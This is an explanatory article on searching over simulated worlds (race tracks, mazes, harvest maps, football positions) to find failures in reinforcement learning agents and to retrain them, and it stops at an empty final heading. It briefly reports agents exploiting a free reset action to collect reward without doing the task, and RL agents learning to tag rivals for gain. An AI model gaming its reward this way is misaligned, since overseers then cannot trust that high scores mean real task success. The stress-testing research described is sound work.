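# Optimising simulated worlds to evaluate and shape reinforcement learning agents

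## Agents, worlds and what it means to optimise a world

A reinforcement learning agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and over many attempts comes to behave in ways that bring more reward. The environment often changes between attempts. A program can lay out a new race track, maze or kitchen table each time, and researchers usually judge an agent by its average score over a batch of these random layouts.

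World optimisation replaces the random draw of layouts with a search. An algorithm repeatedly alters the layout and keeps the changes that increase a chosen quantity. If that quantity is the agent's failure rate, the search finds layouts in which the agent fails. With a different quantity, the same kind of search can select layouts for training an agent.

### An agent in a maze

One example of a world is a square grid with walls, a start cell and a goal cell. The agent occupies one cell and on each step moves up, down, left or right. It may observe only the few cells in front of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses this example to show why the task is harder than it looks from above, since two corridors can look identical to the agent but require different turns. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next move. In current agents the policy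 is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

The reward in this maze is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. One run, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, is an episode; Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, list trips through a maze among their examples. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counted for less:

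G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84. Shorter routes therefore score higher, and an agent that never arrives scores 0. The policy or the maze can be random, so the same agent may get different returns on different runs. The measure used is therefore the expected return, which in practice means an average over several episodes.

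A world is one complete version of the environment, such as a particular maze with every wall, the start and the goal in place. Many papers call this a "level" or an "environment configuration".

### What an average over random worlds hides

In procedural generation, a program called the world generator builds each world from a set of numbers, which may be just a random seed. It became common partly because agents trained on a few fixed worlds memorise them. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated mazes and tested them on separate ones. All the agents reached the highest possible reward, 2.1, on their training mazes, but those trained on only ten did badly on test mazes of every type. A fair test therefore needs held-out worlds, which the agent never met in training. The simplest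 remedy for memorisation is to draw training worlds at random from a fixed distribution, which is called domain randomisation.

Testing an agent on held-out random worlds helps detect memorisation but is much less effective at finding rare failures. Suppose an agent solves every maze the generator can produce except one in 10,000. It will get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 random mazes with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The tester needs about 30,000 random mazes to have a 95% chance of including at least one that the agent fails.

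Such pockets of difficulty arise naturally. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can walk around the door, but in a very small share the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch the key first. An agent that had learned nothing about keys could still score very well on average. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) makes the related point that randomly placed blocks seldom line up into walls, so an agent trained on them may be unable to find its way through a proper maze.

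One partial answer is to report the agent's results on the worst part of the sample as well as the mean. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) does this with conditional value at risk, here the agent's success rate on the worst-performing α% of a large random sample. This helps when the sample includes worlds where the agent does badly, but it can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in worlds outside the sample.

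How often a layout appears in simulation depends on how somebody wrote the generator, and may have little to do with how often the layout occurs in use. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developer may not know in advance how the objects are typically arranged. A stack of boxes that appears in one of 10,000 simulated bins might appear every morning in the warehouse.

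### The search problem

The task of finding a world on purpose, instead of waiting for it to come up, has a compact statement:

w* = argmax M(w, T(w)), taken over all worlds w

T(w) is the record of what the agent observed, did and received in world w. M is the search objective, a single number computed from the world and that record. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) uses essentially this formulation in experiments on race tracks and a resource-gathering game. Its optimiser chooses a short list of numbers z, which the generator G turns into a world, w = G(z).

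In a single evaluation, the optimiser proposes z, the generator builds the maze, the agent runs several episodes in it, and a script computes M and averages it over the episodes. The optimiser receives only this average, then proposes the next z. M can be almost any measurement from a run, such as the failure rate, the number of collisions, the return with its sign reversed (to find worlds where the agent does worst) or the plain return (to find worlds where it does best).

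The search has two uses, which have different requirements. In testing, the policy is frozen, so M is a fixed function of the world. The search produces one or more mazes that an engineer can replay to see what went wrong. Even a single solvable maze in which the agent reliably fails is useful, however hard or odd the maze is.

When the search chooses training worlds, the policy changes as the agent learns, and M changes with it. A maze that the agent fails to solve early in training may become easy later, so one search is seldom enough. Setting the difficulty also takes more care, because an agent that never reaches the goal never receives the reward it is supposed to learn from. Continually choosing or generating worlds to suit the agent's current ability is called unsupervised environment design, a term that Dennis and colleagues proposed. Domain randomisation is the limiting case in which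 the choice of worlds does not depend on the agent.

### Searching without a gradient

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the error. A search over mazes usually has no gradient to follow, because a wall is either there or not, the simulator is ordinary code that doesn't provide gradients, and M can be calculated only after whole episodes. The optimiser therefore has to treat the generator, the simulator and the agent together as a black box that takes in numbers and returns a score. It could draw inputs at random and keep the best, but it would then not be using earlier results to choose new inputs.

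A standard method that does use it is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026), in *The Modular CMA-ES*, describe it as one of the most widely used algorithms for black-box optimisation over continuous numbers. It keeps a cloud of probability over the generator's n inputs, in the form of a normal distribution with a centre m, an overall size σ and a shape C (the covariance matrix, which records how far the cloud extends in each direction and which inputs vary together). The cloud starts out round. Each generation then runs through five steps, which Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out in full:

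1. Sample λ candidates from the cloud. The default is λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, which makes 10 candidates for a generator with ten inputs.
2. Build a world from each candidate, run the agent in it, and rank the candidates by M.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better half. With ten candidates, the default formula gives the best one a weight of about 0.46 and the fifth about 0.03.
4. Reshape the cloud, so that it stretches along the directions that led to good candidates.
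5. Adjust the size. If the centre's recent moves all pointed roughly the same way, σ grows, because fewer and longer steps would have covered the same ground. If the moves cancelled each other out, σ shrinks.

The fourth step is what gives the method its name. In simplified form the update is

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂Σaᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

where yᵢ is the step from the old centre to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, aᵢ is that candidate's weight from the third step, p is a fading sum of the centre's recent moves, and c₁ and c₂ are small learning rates. Each product yᵢyᵢᵀ adds a little width to the cloud along the direction yᵢ, so the next generation is more likely to try steps like the ones that just worked.

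Suppose a generator has two inputs, the density of walls and the distance from start to goal, and an agent gets lost only when both are high. The best candidates in the first generation will tend to have above-average values of both. The centre of the sampling distribution moves towards those values and the distribution lengthens along the diagonal, so later samples raise density and distance together.

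CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so any rescaling of M that preserves their order leaves the search unchanged. But it can't learn from candidates that all tie. If M is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the agent solves all ten candidate mazes, there is nothing to rank. Hansen treats a flat objective like this as a reason to stop and reconsider its formulation. This is a serious problem when searching for rare failures, because nearly all of the space is flat at the start. A graded measure, such as the number of steps the agent took or how near it came to a collision, lets the search rank candidates before it has found any failures.

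The search can also settle on a local optimum, a maze that is worse for the agent than all nearby mazes but not the worst possible. Larger populations and fresh restarts reduce this risk. The rule for σ works poorly when the scores are very noisy, as they are when an agent solves a maze on one run and fails it on the next. Running more episodes per maze reduces the noise but increases computing time proportionally.

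Bayesian optimisation is the usual alternative when each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes its two parts. The first is a statistical model of the objective, normally a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for every untested world and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the worlds already tested. The second is an acquisition function, which uses these predictions to choose which world to test next. The most common is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

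Suppose the worst maze found so far has a failure rate of 0.70. The model predicts a failure rate of 0.72 for maze A, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.60 for maze B, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The expected improvement is about 0.022 for A and 0.040 for B. The rule selects B for the next test because its greater uncertainty outweighs its lower predicted failure rate.

Frazier says the method best suits problems with fewer than 20 inputs and at most a few hundred evaluations, each of which may take minutes or hours. A slow robot simulator fits that description. If a grid maze runs in a fraction of a second, an evolution strategy has time to try more worlds.

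### Regret

Neither optimiser can make up for a badly chosen objective. Minimising the agent's return is the most obvious choice, but it is a bad one for many purposes because a return of 0 may mean either that the agent is weak or that a solid wall blocks the goal.

Regret separates these cases. It is the return that the best possible policy would get in a world, minus the return that the agent gets there:

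regret(π, w) = U(π*, w) − U(π, w)

where π is the agent's policy, π* is the best policy for world w, and U is expected return. Consider three mazes:

| Maze | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

A search that minimises return selects the unsolvable maze, since 0 is the lowest figure in the second column. A tester learns nothing about the agent from that maze, and no agent could learn to solve it. A search that maximises regret selects the hard maze, where the agent's return falls 0.7 short of what is achievable. When Dennis and colleagues trained an adversary to minimise the agent's reward, it produced mazes with unreachable goals, so they based their training method on regret.

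The values in the third column are hard to obtain because, as Mead and colleagues note, finding the best possible policy for every candidate world is infeasible in most environments. Practical methods therefore estimate the best possible return. A common substitute is the return of a reference policy, which is another policy run in the same world. The reference policy's true expected return cannot exceed the best possible, so apart from sampling noise, any error in the estimated regret is an underestimate. If the reference policy gets 0.6 in the hard maze, the estimated regret is 0.4 and the search still correctly picks that maze. If it gets only 0.2, the same as the agent, the estimate drops to 0 and the search picks the easy maze, which has a regret of 0.05.

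Estimates that rely on a network's own prediction of future reward can err in the opposite direction. Mead and colleagues point out that such a network may predict too much reward in a maze that has no solution. The maze then gets a high score, which brings back the problem regret was meant to remove. They therefore set the score to zero for any world the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible mazes, but also solvable ones that the agent has failed every time so far. The rule may be tolerable for choosing training worlds, but a tester looking for total failures would be discarding the worlds they need to find.

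## The World Agent: one search used to test agents and to retrain them

Richard Everett, Adam Cobb, Andrew Markham and Stephen Roberts of the University of Oxford used the same search first to test trained agents and then to choose the worlds on which new agents trained. Their three-page conference abstract of 2019, *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports the main results, and a longer manuscript with the same title describes the set-up. Their system, the World Agent, consists of a world generator and an optimiser, usually CMA-ES, and has no policy of its own. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, a paper from the same period by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, describes a search for mazes that defeat trained agents.

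The World Agent works in three phases. First, the generator produces a batch of worlds from random inputs. Second, agents train on those worlds. Third, the agents stop learning, and the optimiser searches for worlds that raise or lower a chosen measurement, such as the reward or the rate of crashes. One pass through the phases tests the agents. For retraining, the researchers repeat the phases, this time training new agents on a batch of worlds that have a property they want.

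### Ten numbers for a whole world

CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation both need a short list of numbers that they can vary gradually. An ordinary track generator seldom has one, because it builds tracks from rules and a random seed, and neighbouring seeds such as 41 and 42 give unrelated tracks. Searching over the pixels of a track image is no better. Everett and colleagues shrank each track to a 64 × 64 image, but that still has 4,096 pixels, so the covariance matrix in CMA-ES would have about 8.4 million separate entries. Almost any random change to the pixels would also break the track.

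They got their short list from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data and restore it. The encoder reads a world and outputs a normal distribution over ten numbers, written z. The decoder takes a z drawn from that distribution and tries to rebuild the world. Training on 10,000 example worlds x maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution, p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original world, and KL measures how far q is from a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second pulls the codes of all 10,000 worlds together around zero, which leaves few gaps between them, so a random z usually decodes to something that looks like a world. Neighbouring values of z also tend to decode to similar worlds, and a search that moves in small steps depends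 on this. After training, the decoder alone serves as the generator. With ten inputs the covariance matrix has only 55 separate entries.

The decoder's output may break the rules of the game, so another step turns it into a valid world. In racing, the researchers replaced each decoded track with the most similar track from the ordinary generator. In the harvest game, they adjusted every decoded map to hold the same number of resources.

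In the racing version of this step, the search can only try tracks that the ordinary generator makes, and the ten numbers select which one. Any crash it finds is therefore on a track the agent could have met in training, which is an advantage. But if the agent drives badly on some shape that the generator never draws, the search will miss that weakness. The objective is also flat in places, because many values of z lead to the same track.

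*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) later used a stricter repair. It generated kitchens for the video game Overcooked, in which a robot and a simulated human cook soup together. A kitchen of 15 × 10 tiles, with eight kinds of tile, has about 2.9 × 10¹³⁵ possible layouts. The generator was a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce output that a second network cannot distinguish from real examples. Its training data were 77 human-designed kitchens and their mirror images. Most of the kitchens it produced were unplayable, for example because they had no pot or had a counter that nobody could reach. An integer-programming solver then made each kitchen playable with the edits that had the lowest total penalty, where moving an object one tile counted as 1 and deleting it counted as 20.

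Fontaine and colleagues also measured what the search and the compression each contributed. Their optimiser, a relative of CMA-ES, fills an archive with kitchens that make the team behave in different ways. In one run of 10,000 evaluations it filled 624 places, while random values of z, with the same generator and repair, filled 563. So most of the variety came from the generator, and the search mainly added unusual kitchens, such as ones with narrow corridors leading to dead ends. When they searched over tiles directly, the repaired kitchens were playable but had empty rooms and little of the symmetry of human designs. On this evidence, compression is useful mostly because it keeps the worlds realistic.

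### The worst and best worlds

The racing agent is a disc that can push itself in one of four directions at each step. It observes its surroundings, its position and its velocity. It earns points in proportion to its speed along the track and loses 0.2 points at each step. If it leaves the track, it loses 300 points and the episode ends.

In the harvest game, four agents share a grid of walls and apples. An agent gets one point for each apple it steps on. Apples grow back faster near other apples, so agents that strip an area bare leave fewer apples for everyone later. Each agent learned separately with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action. The game is a version of one that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

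Everett and colleagues first ran the trained agents on 1,000 random worlds, then used CMA-ES to search for the worlds that gave the lowest and highest rewards. In each generation, CMA-ES proposed 21 worlds and averaged the reward over eight runs in each, for a total of 168 episodes. The rewards below are on a scale from 0 to 1, and those for the harvest game are group totals.

| Game | Average over random worlds | Worst world found | Best world found |
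|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Harvest | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The agent consistently crashed on the worst race track, which has many sharp, unexpected corners, but never on the best, which is close to a plain rectangle. In the worst harvest world the apples lie far apart, while the best has no walls and its apples grow in clumps.

The two low scores mean different things. In Perolat and colleagues' version of the harvest game, an eaten apple can grow back only if another apple is within two cells. The chance of regrowth at each step is 1% with one or two neighbouring apples and 10% with more than four. Even perfect agents would therefore collect very little on a map of scattered apples. A search that minimises return in mazes finds a maze with no route to the goal, and this optimiser, which was minimising reward, similarly found a barren map, so the 0.05 is weak evidence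 about how well the agents play.

The racing result is better evidence of a weakness in the agent. The track came from the ordinary generator, and a slower driver could probably have completed it, though nobody ran a reference policy to check. But a tester could have found this weakness without any search by counting crashes, because the agent crashed in 11% of episodes on random tracks. The average reward of 0.87 does not show this. The search did add a track on which the agent reliably fails, which is useful to an engineer who wants to know why.

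Eight runs per world is not many, and an optimiser that keeps the lowest of many averages will tend to keep unlucky ones. Suppose the agent crashes half the time on a certain kind of track. It will crash eight times out of eight with probability 1/256, so among 1,000 such tracks about four will look hopeless while being no worse than the rest. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, met what looks like the same problem when using CMA-ES to search for reward functions. The three best candidates scored between 0.68 and 0.71 during the search and between 0.50 and 0.60 on fresh random seeds. (The three best from a random search of equal length went up on fresh seeds, which selection by luck can't explain, so the change of seeds may account for part of both shifts.)

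Luck cannot explain the main racing result. At a crash rate of 0.11, the chance of eight crashes in a row is about two in 100 million, so a track that produces them is certainly much harder than average. But the track may not be quite as bad as 0.13 suggests, and rerunning it for a few dozen new episodes would give a fairer figure.

Everett and colleagues compared how well their two optimisers minimised reward in racing. Both sampled many tracks with rewards far below the average for random tracks. More of CMA-ES's samples were at the bottom of the range, but Bayesian optimisation used only a fifth as many samples. The extra samples add little time in a toy racing game that runs quickly.

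Since then, researchers have tried to cut the number of simulator runs much further. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictive model on the log of an agent's own training. Given a proposed world, the model generates an imitation episode and estimates whether the agent will fail, so the simulator runs only the 50 worlds that the search finally proposes. One agent parks a car and fails in about 1.4% of the logged layouts. For that agent, the best version of the method found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 tests, against 0.5 for random choice. Another drives around generated tracks using camera images and fails on 12.8% of them. For that agent, the method found 12.2 new failures, whereas 50 random tracks would contain about six. Searching improved on random choice far more for the agent that rarely failed. The World Agent's racer had a crash rate of 11%, close to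 the second agent's failure rate.

### Retraining on tracks that cause crashes

For the retraining experiment, Everett and colleagues collected tracks on which the agent was more likely than not to crash. These tend to have at least one sharp corner. They trained new agents only on these tracks, then ran them on random tracks like those in the first test. The new agents' crash rate was 0.04, down from 0.11, but they earned 5% less reward because they drove more slowly.

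The fall in reward is a little surprising, because the penalty for a crash is 300 points. Seven fewer crashes per hundred episodes save an average of 21 points per episode, so the slower driving must have lost more than that. Judged by the reward function, the original agent balanced speed and safety better on random tracks. Retraining shifted that balance without changing the reward function, by making dangerous corners much more common in training than they are in the test. A heavier crash penalty, with training on ordinary random tracks, might have had the same effect. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the benefit depended on the search.

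Hard worlds do not always make good training material. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for objects in simulated houses. One reinforcement learning agent had a success rate of 82.1%. Further training in the houses where it failed most often raised this to only 82.4%. It reached 85.4% after training in houses that targeted its main weakness and that it could solve in two or three attempts out of five. Hard worlds may be more useful in racing, where the agent is rewarded for progress at every step, so one that crashes at the third corner has already had some useful feedback from the first two.

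The retrained racers were tested only on random tracks, and Everett and colleagues left further rounds of the method to future work, so nobody knows what a second search would have found. An average crash rate of 0.04 could come from an agent that always crashes on 4% of tracks and never on the others, or from one that has a 4% chance of crashing on every track. A second search could tell them apart, because only the first agent has tracks on which it is certain to crash.

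Later experiments suggest that a second search would probably have found weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to propose features of a house that might predict failure, such as the share of the route that an agent must cover before the target comes into view, and kept the features that did predict it. They then retrained two agents once and gave a third, a Gemini model, a worked example in its prompt instead. All three succeeded about three percentage points more often. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the diagnosis, the two retrained agents still had the same main weakness, but the Gemini model's had changed.

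The worlds that cause failure can change as well. Xu and colleagues tested the finished agent for their camera-driven car again on 5,162 tracks from its training log. It passed 227 tracks logged as failures and failed 291 logged as passes. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but there are too many for the old list of failed tracks to serve as a test of the finished agent. A proper comparison for the World Agent would run the same search, with the same budget, against both the original and the retrained racer. It would also run each racer on the other's worst tracks, which would show whether retraining removed the weakness or moved it to other tracks.

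Robotics research still pairs search with retraining in this way. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for scenes in which a robot's control model fails, then fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs in those scenes.

### Retraining on peaceful worlds

In the second retraining experiment, one of the four harvesting agents can also tag the others by firing a beam three cells wide, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. It can use the beam to keep the others away from the apples. Agents trained on random worlds produced a lot of conflict, which Everett and colleagues measure by the number of steps agents spend out of the game.

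Their measure of fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. With four agents, it equals 1 if they all collect the same amount and 0.25 if one of them collects everything.

The researchers then sampled worlds in which no agent lost any time to tagging for a whole episode. In most of these, walls separate the tagging agent from the other three. New agents with the same reward function trained on these worlds and then played on random ones. Conflict fell from 0.51 to 0.05 and equality rose from 0.33 to 0.78. If the three unarmed agents get equal shares, and the equality figures are on the formula's own scale, the tagging agent's share of the apples dropped from about 92% to about 47%, which is still nearly twice an equal share.

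The group as a whole collected less. Everett and colleagues attribute this to the apples being less "privatised", and earlier experiments by Perolat and colleagues show why that matters. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could tag. It took over a small territory and kept its stock of apples healthy, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map. In another, all twelve could tag, and the conflict kept so many of them out of action that the apples survived. When the researchers disabled the tagging beam, the agents used up the apples sooner. Tagging is a crude way to prevent overharvesting, but the peaceful agents had no other.

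Walls do not always make outcomes fairer. Perolat and colleagues also gave all their agents the beam and compared maps with different walls. Inequality was greater where each region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard the entrance and keep the region for itself. In the World Agent's peaceful worlds, walls reduced inequality because they separated the only agent with a beam from the agents it could have tagged.

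### A changed disposition or a missing lesson

Everett and colleagues attribute the result to the tagging agent never learning to connect tagging with extra reward. In a sealed room, firing the beam uses up a step and gains nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default that Perolat and colleagues used, delaying all future reward by one step lowers its value by 1%. That small difference can be enough for a well-trained network to rank tagging below walking towards an apple. The agent has learned that firing the beam wastes a little time, but it has had little or no experience of what happens when a rival is standing next to the last few apples.

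Agents that have learned to live peacefully can later turn to conflict, even if their reward function doesn't change. In the experiment where all twelve agents could tag, apples were plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes, and the agents quickly learned to avoid tagging because it brought no benefit. A tester who examined them at that point would have reported a peaceful group. Then they became so efficient at harvesting that they wiped out the stock in every episode. From around episode 1,500, agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce, because removing a rival left more for themselves. The conflict later spread to times of plenty. Perolat and colleagues found that by episode 3,000, a policy that tagged earned more than one that didn't, however many of the other agents were tagging.

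The retrained tagger from the walled worlds is in a similar position to those early agents. It still has the beam, and its reward still depends only on the apples it collects. Deep Q-networks try random actions as they learn, so if it went on learning in open worlds, it would sometimes tag by accident and sometimes collect more apples as a result. Its good behaviour therefore seems to come from not having learned that tagging can increase its reward, rather than from a changed disposition.

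The agent's disposition would change only if it met situations in which tagging brings in more apples and learned to hold back anyway. A designer could aim for that by changing the reward, for instance by penalising the agent for every tag or giving it a share of what the others collect. Further experience in open worlds would reinforce its restraint under the new reward, but weaken it if the reward still favoured tagging.

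The retrained racers met the danger in training and were penalised for it many times, but their caution suits tracks with many sharp corners. Faster driving earns more reward on random tracks, so further training there would probably bring back some of the speed, and perhaps some of the crashes.

The retrained agent seldom tagged, even on random worlds outside its training set, where the original agent had tagged often. Its policy also stops changing once learning ends. But training gave it hardly any evidence about close encounters with a rival, so even with a frozen policy, its behaviour in them depends on how the network happens to generalise. Its average conflict of 0.05 could come from a little tagging in every world or from heavy tagging in a few.

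Metoyer found that agents can do much worse when they get an opportunity that was absent during selection. The search had picked a reward function that helped agents learn to find a key and open a door. Metoyer then added a free reset action, which let agents collect the extra reward without making progress on the task, and trained agents from scratch. Their success rate, averaged over training, was 0.14, compared with 0.83 without the reset. Metoyer concluded that a "selection environment can only select against failures it contains". These agents were still learning, so they more closely resemble a tagger that keeps learning after it leaves the walled worlds.

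Two further experiments would help settle the question. The first would run the optimiser against the frozen peaceful agents to maximise conflict and see whether the tagger still attacks in some worlds. The second would let the tagger resume learning in open worlds alongside a new agent, and count the episodes each needs before it tags as often as the original did. If both take equally long, the agent learned nothing durable about tagging from the walls. If the retrained tagger takes far longer, withholding the opportunity early on leaves some lasting reluctance.

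## Searching mazes and football matches for an agent's mistakes

Random testing would also have revealed the weakness of the World Agent's racer. Two other studies searched for failures in agents that looked much stronger. Ruderman and colleagues tested agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes, and a group at University College London and Meta tested an artificial football team.

### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

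The maze agents see their surroundings in first person and look for a goal in a program-generated maze. Reinforcement learning agents had recently reached human-level average performance at this task. Ruderman and colleagues optimised the structure of the mazes against such agents and found some mazes, including surprisingly simple ones, in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes this and related work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One of the methods is a gradient-free search that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure, but the search found such mazes. The probability of failure stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

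Removing walls makes the result much more convincing, because a search that minimises reward may have found an unsolvable maze. If the maze is simple, a person can see from its plan whether there is a route to the goal, without needing a reference policy to show that success was possible. Programmers shrink a failing input similarly, deleting one piece at a time for as long as the program still fails. If an agent still fails in a 40-wall maze after 35 walls have been removed, the engineer has only five walls to consider.

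To explain why a capable agent would fail in a simple maze, Ruderman and colleagues ask whether the distribution of mazes contains important biases. The usual generator may rarely produce very open mazes, which would give an agent plenty of practice at following corridors but little at crossing open space.

Mazes that caused one agent to fail also caused others to fail, including agents with significantly different network architectures. This makes it less likely that each failure was an accident of one network's weights, and suggests a cause the agents shared, such as the mazes they trained on or the way they learned.

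Transfer lets a tester try the results of one computationally intensive search on the next agent with little extra computation. It also makes a second agent less useful as a backup. Suppose two agents each fail in one maze out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in only one maze out of 100 million. If they fail in the same mazes, both fail in one out of 10,000, so the backup prevents no failures.

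Some failures carry over less well. The camera-driven car in the previous section passed many tracks that its training log listed as failures. That log was recorded while the agent was still learning, whereas the maze search looked for worlds in which a trained agent fails nearly every time. Failures of that kind are probably more stable.

### A football team under test

The football study tested TiZero, a policy that plays eleven-a-side matches in Google Research Football, a simulator with realistic physics. TiZero learned from scratch through a hand-crafted curriculum and matches against itself, training for 45 days on a large distributed computing system. It beat earlier methods by a wide margin. A single network controls the ten outfield players. Each player receives its own description of the match and chooses among 19 actions, such as passing, shooting and sprinting. The game's own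 code controls the goalkeepers.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) searches for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly. Its method, MADRID, treats each placement of the 20 outfield players and the ball as a world, described by 42 numbers, two coordinates for each player and the ball. The match runs from there for at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game, and stops at the first goal.

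Unlike the World Agent's race tracks, these worlds need no trained generator. Almost any 42 coordinates inside the pitch make a playable start, so the search can work on the coordinates directly. However, the initial worlds place both teams at random across the pitch, in formations a real match would seldom produce.

### An archive in place of a single winner

CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation concentrate on the best world they can find. MADRID instead uses quality-diversity search, which returns a large collection of diverse worlds in which the agent does badly. It is based on MAP-Elites, a simple and popular quality-diversity algorithm.

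A tester chooses a few features that describe a world and divides their range into cells, and MAP-Elites then keeps an archive with one place per cell. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the two coordinates of the ball, because they separate attacking situations from defensive ones, and divided the pitch into 160 equal cells. They kept a separate set of cells for each of 51 reference policies, for a total of 8,160 places. Forty-eight of these policies are checkpoints, copies of TiZero that its developers saved during training. The other three are the easy, medium and hard bots that come with the game.

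The search begins by putting random worlds into the archive. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored world, together with the reference policy it belongs to.
2. Shift the players and the ball by adding normally distributed noise to their coordinates.
3. Estimate TiZero's regret in the new world with the same reference policy, averaging over four repetitions.
4. Find the cell that contains the ball's new position. If that cell is empty, or holds a world with a lower estimate, store the new world there. Otherwise discard it.

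Suppose the search picks a world in which the ball is on the left wing and the estimated regret is 0.5. The noise moves the ball into the next cell, and the new world's estimated regret is 0.75. If the world already in that cell scores 0.25, the new one replaces it. If the existing world scores 1, the search discards the new one. The original world keeps its place in both cases, because the search compares a new world only with the one already in the cell where the new world falls.

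A fairly harmless position can therefore survive for a long time if nothing worse for TiZero turns up in the same cell. Such positions are useful as stepping stones, because a few small changes to a mildly difficult position on the left wing may lead to one in the penalty area where TiZero does very badly. A search that concentrated on the current worst case might never reach it.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version called CMA-ME, which combines MAP-Elites with CMA-ES. It adapts the noise in the second step to favour the kinds of change that have recently improved the archive. The noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the random starts cover a 1.8 by 0.8 area of the pitch, so a typical early change is fairly large, at about an eighth of the area's width.

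### What a weaker team can prove

To estimate regret, MADRID lets a reference policy and TiZero take turns on the same side, from the same positions and against the same opponent, which is always TiZero:

estimated regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

T is TiZero and R is the reference policy. V(A, B) is A's average result against B, where a goal for A counts as 1, a goal for B as −1 and no goal as 0.

Suppose the medium bot scores in three of its four matches and the fourth is goalless, for an average of 0.75. When TiZero takes the bot's place, it concedes in one match and the other three are goalless, for an average of −0.25. The estimated regret is the difference, 1. TiZero would probably beat this bot over a full game, but from this position it failed to find better play that a simple bot managed.

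Football is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both sides play perfectly, neither can do better on average by changing its own policy alone. So if TiZero played both sides of a position perfectly, V(R, T) could not exceed V(T, T) for any team R. If a reference policy has a higher true average, TiZero must make a mistake somewhere in playing that position.

The formula does not prove at which end of the pitch TiZero made its mistake. TiZero's players always sprint, and they defend by trying to block an opponent rather than by tackling. In one of the worlds, an attacker from the reference team runs slowly past three of them and scores. The formula counts this against the TiZero side that failed to score from the same start, but the defenders made the more serious mistake. TiZero learned by playing against itself, so its defenders probably had little practice against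 slow attackers.

Weak players can beat strong ones in this way even when the strong player looks invincible. Samvelyan and colleagues mention an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program, in which researchers trained policies specifically to defeat it. The policies won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, although human amateurs easily beat the same policies.

The estimate is only a lower bound on regret, because the best possible team would do at least as well as the best of the 51 references:

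regret(T, w) ≥ maxᵢ V(Rᵢ, T) − V(T, T)

Adding reference policies can raise the right-hand side of the inequality but never lower it, so a weak policy is worth including if it is good at something the others are bad at. The inequality holds for true averages, but four repetitions of a game give only rough estimates of them, because the same shot may or may not go in.

Transfer of failures makes the regret estimate less reliable. Most of the references are earlier versions of the policy under test. If they all share one of its weaknesses, none of them will show that better play was possible, and the estimate may be close to zero even where the true regret is large. The three bots offer some protection because they follow the game's built-in rules of thumb and are independent of TiZero's training. A set of policies from unrelated developers would offer more protection.

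### What the search found in TiZero

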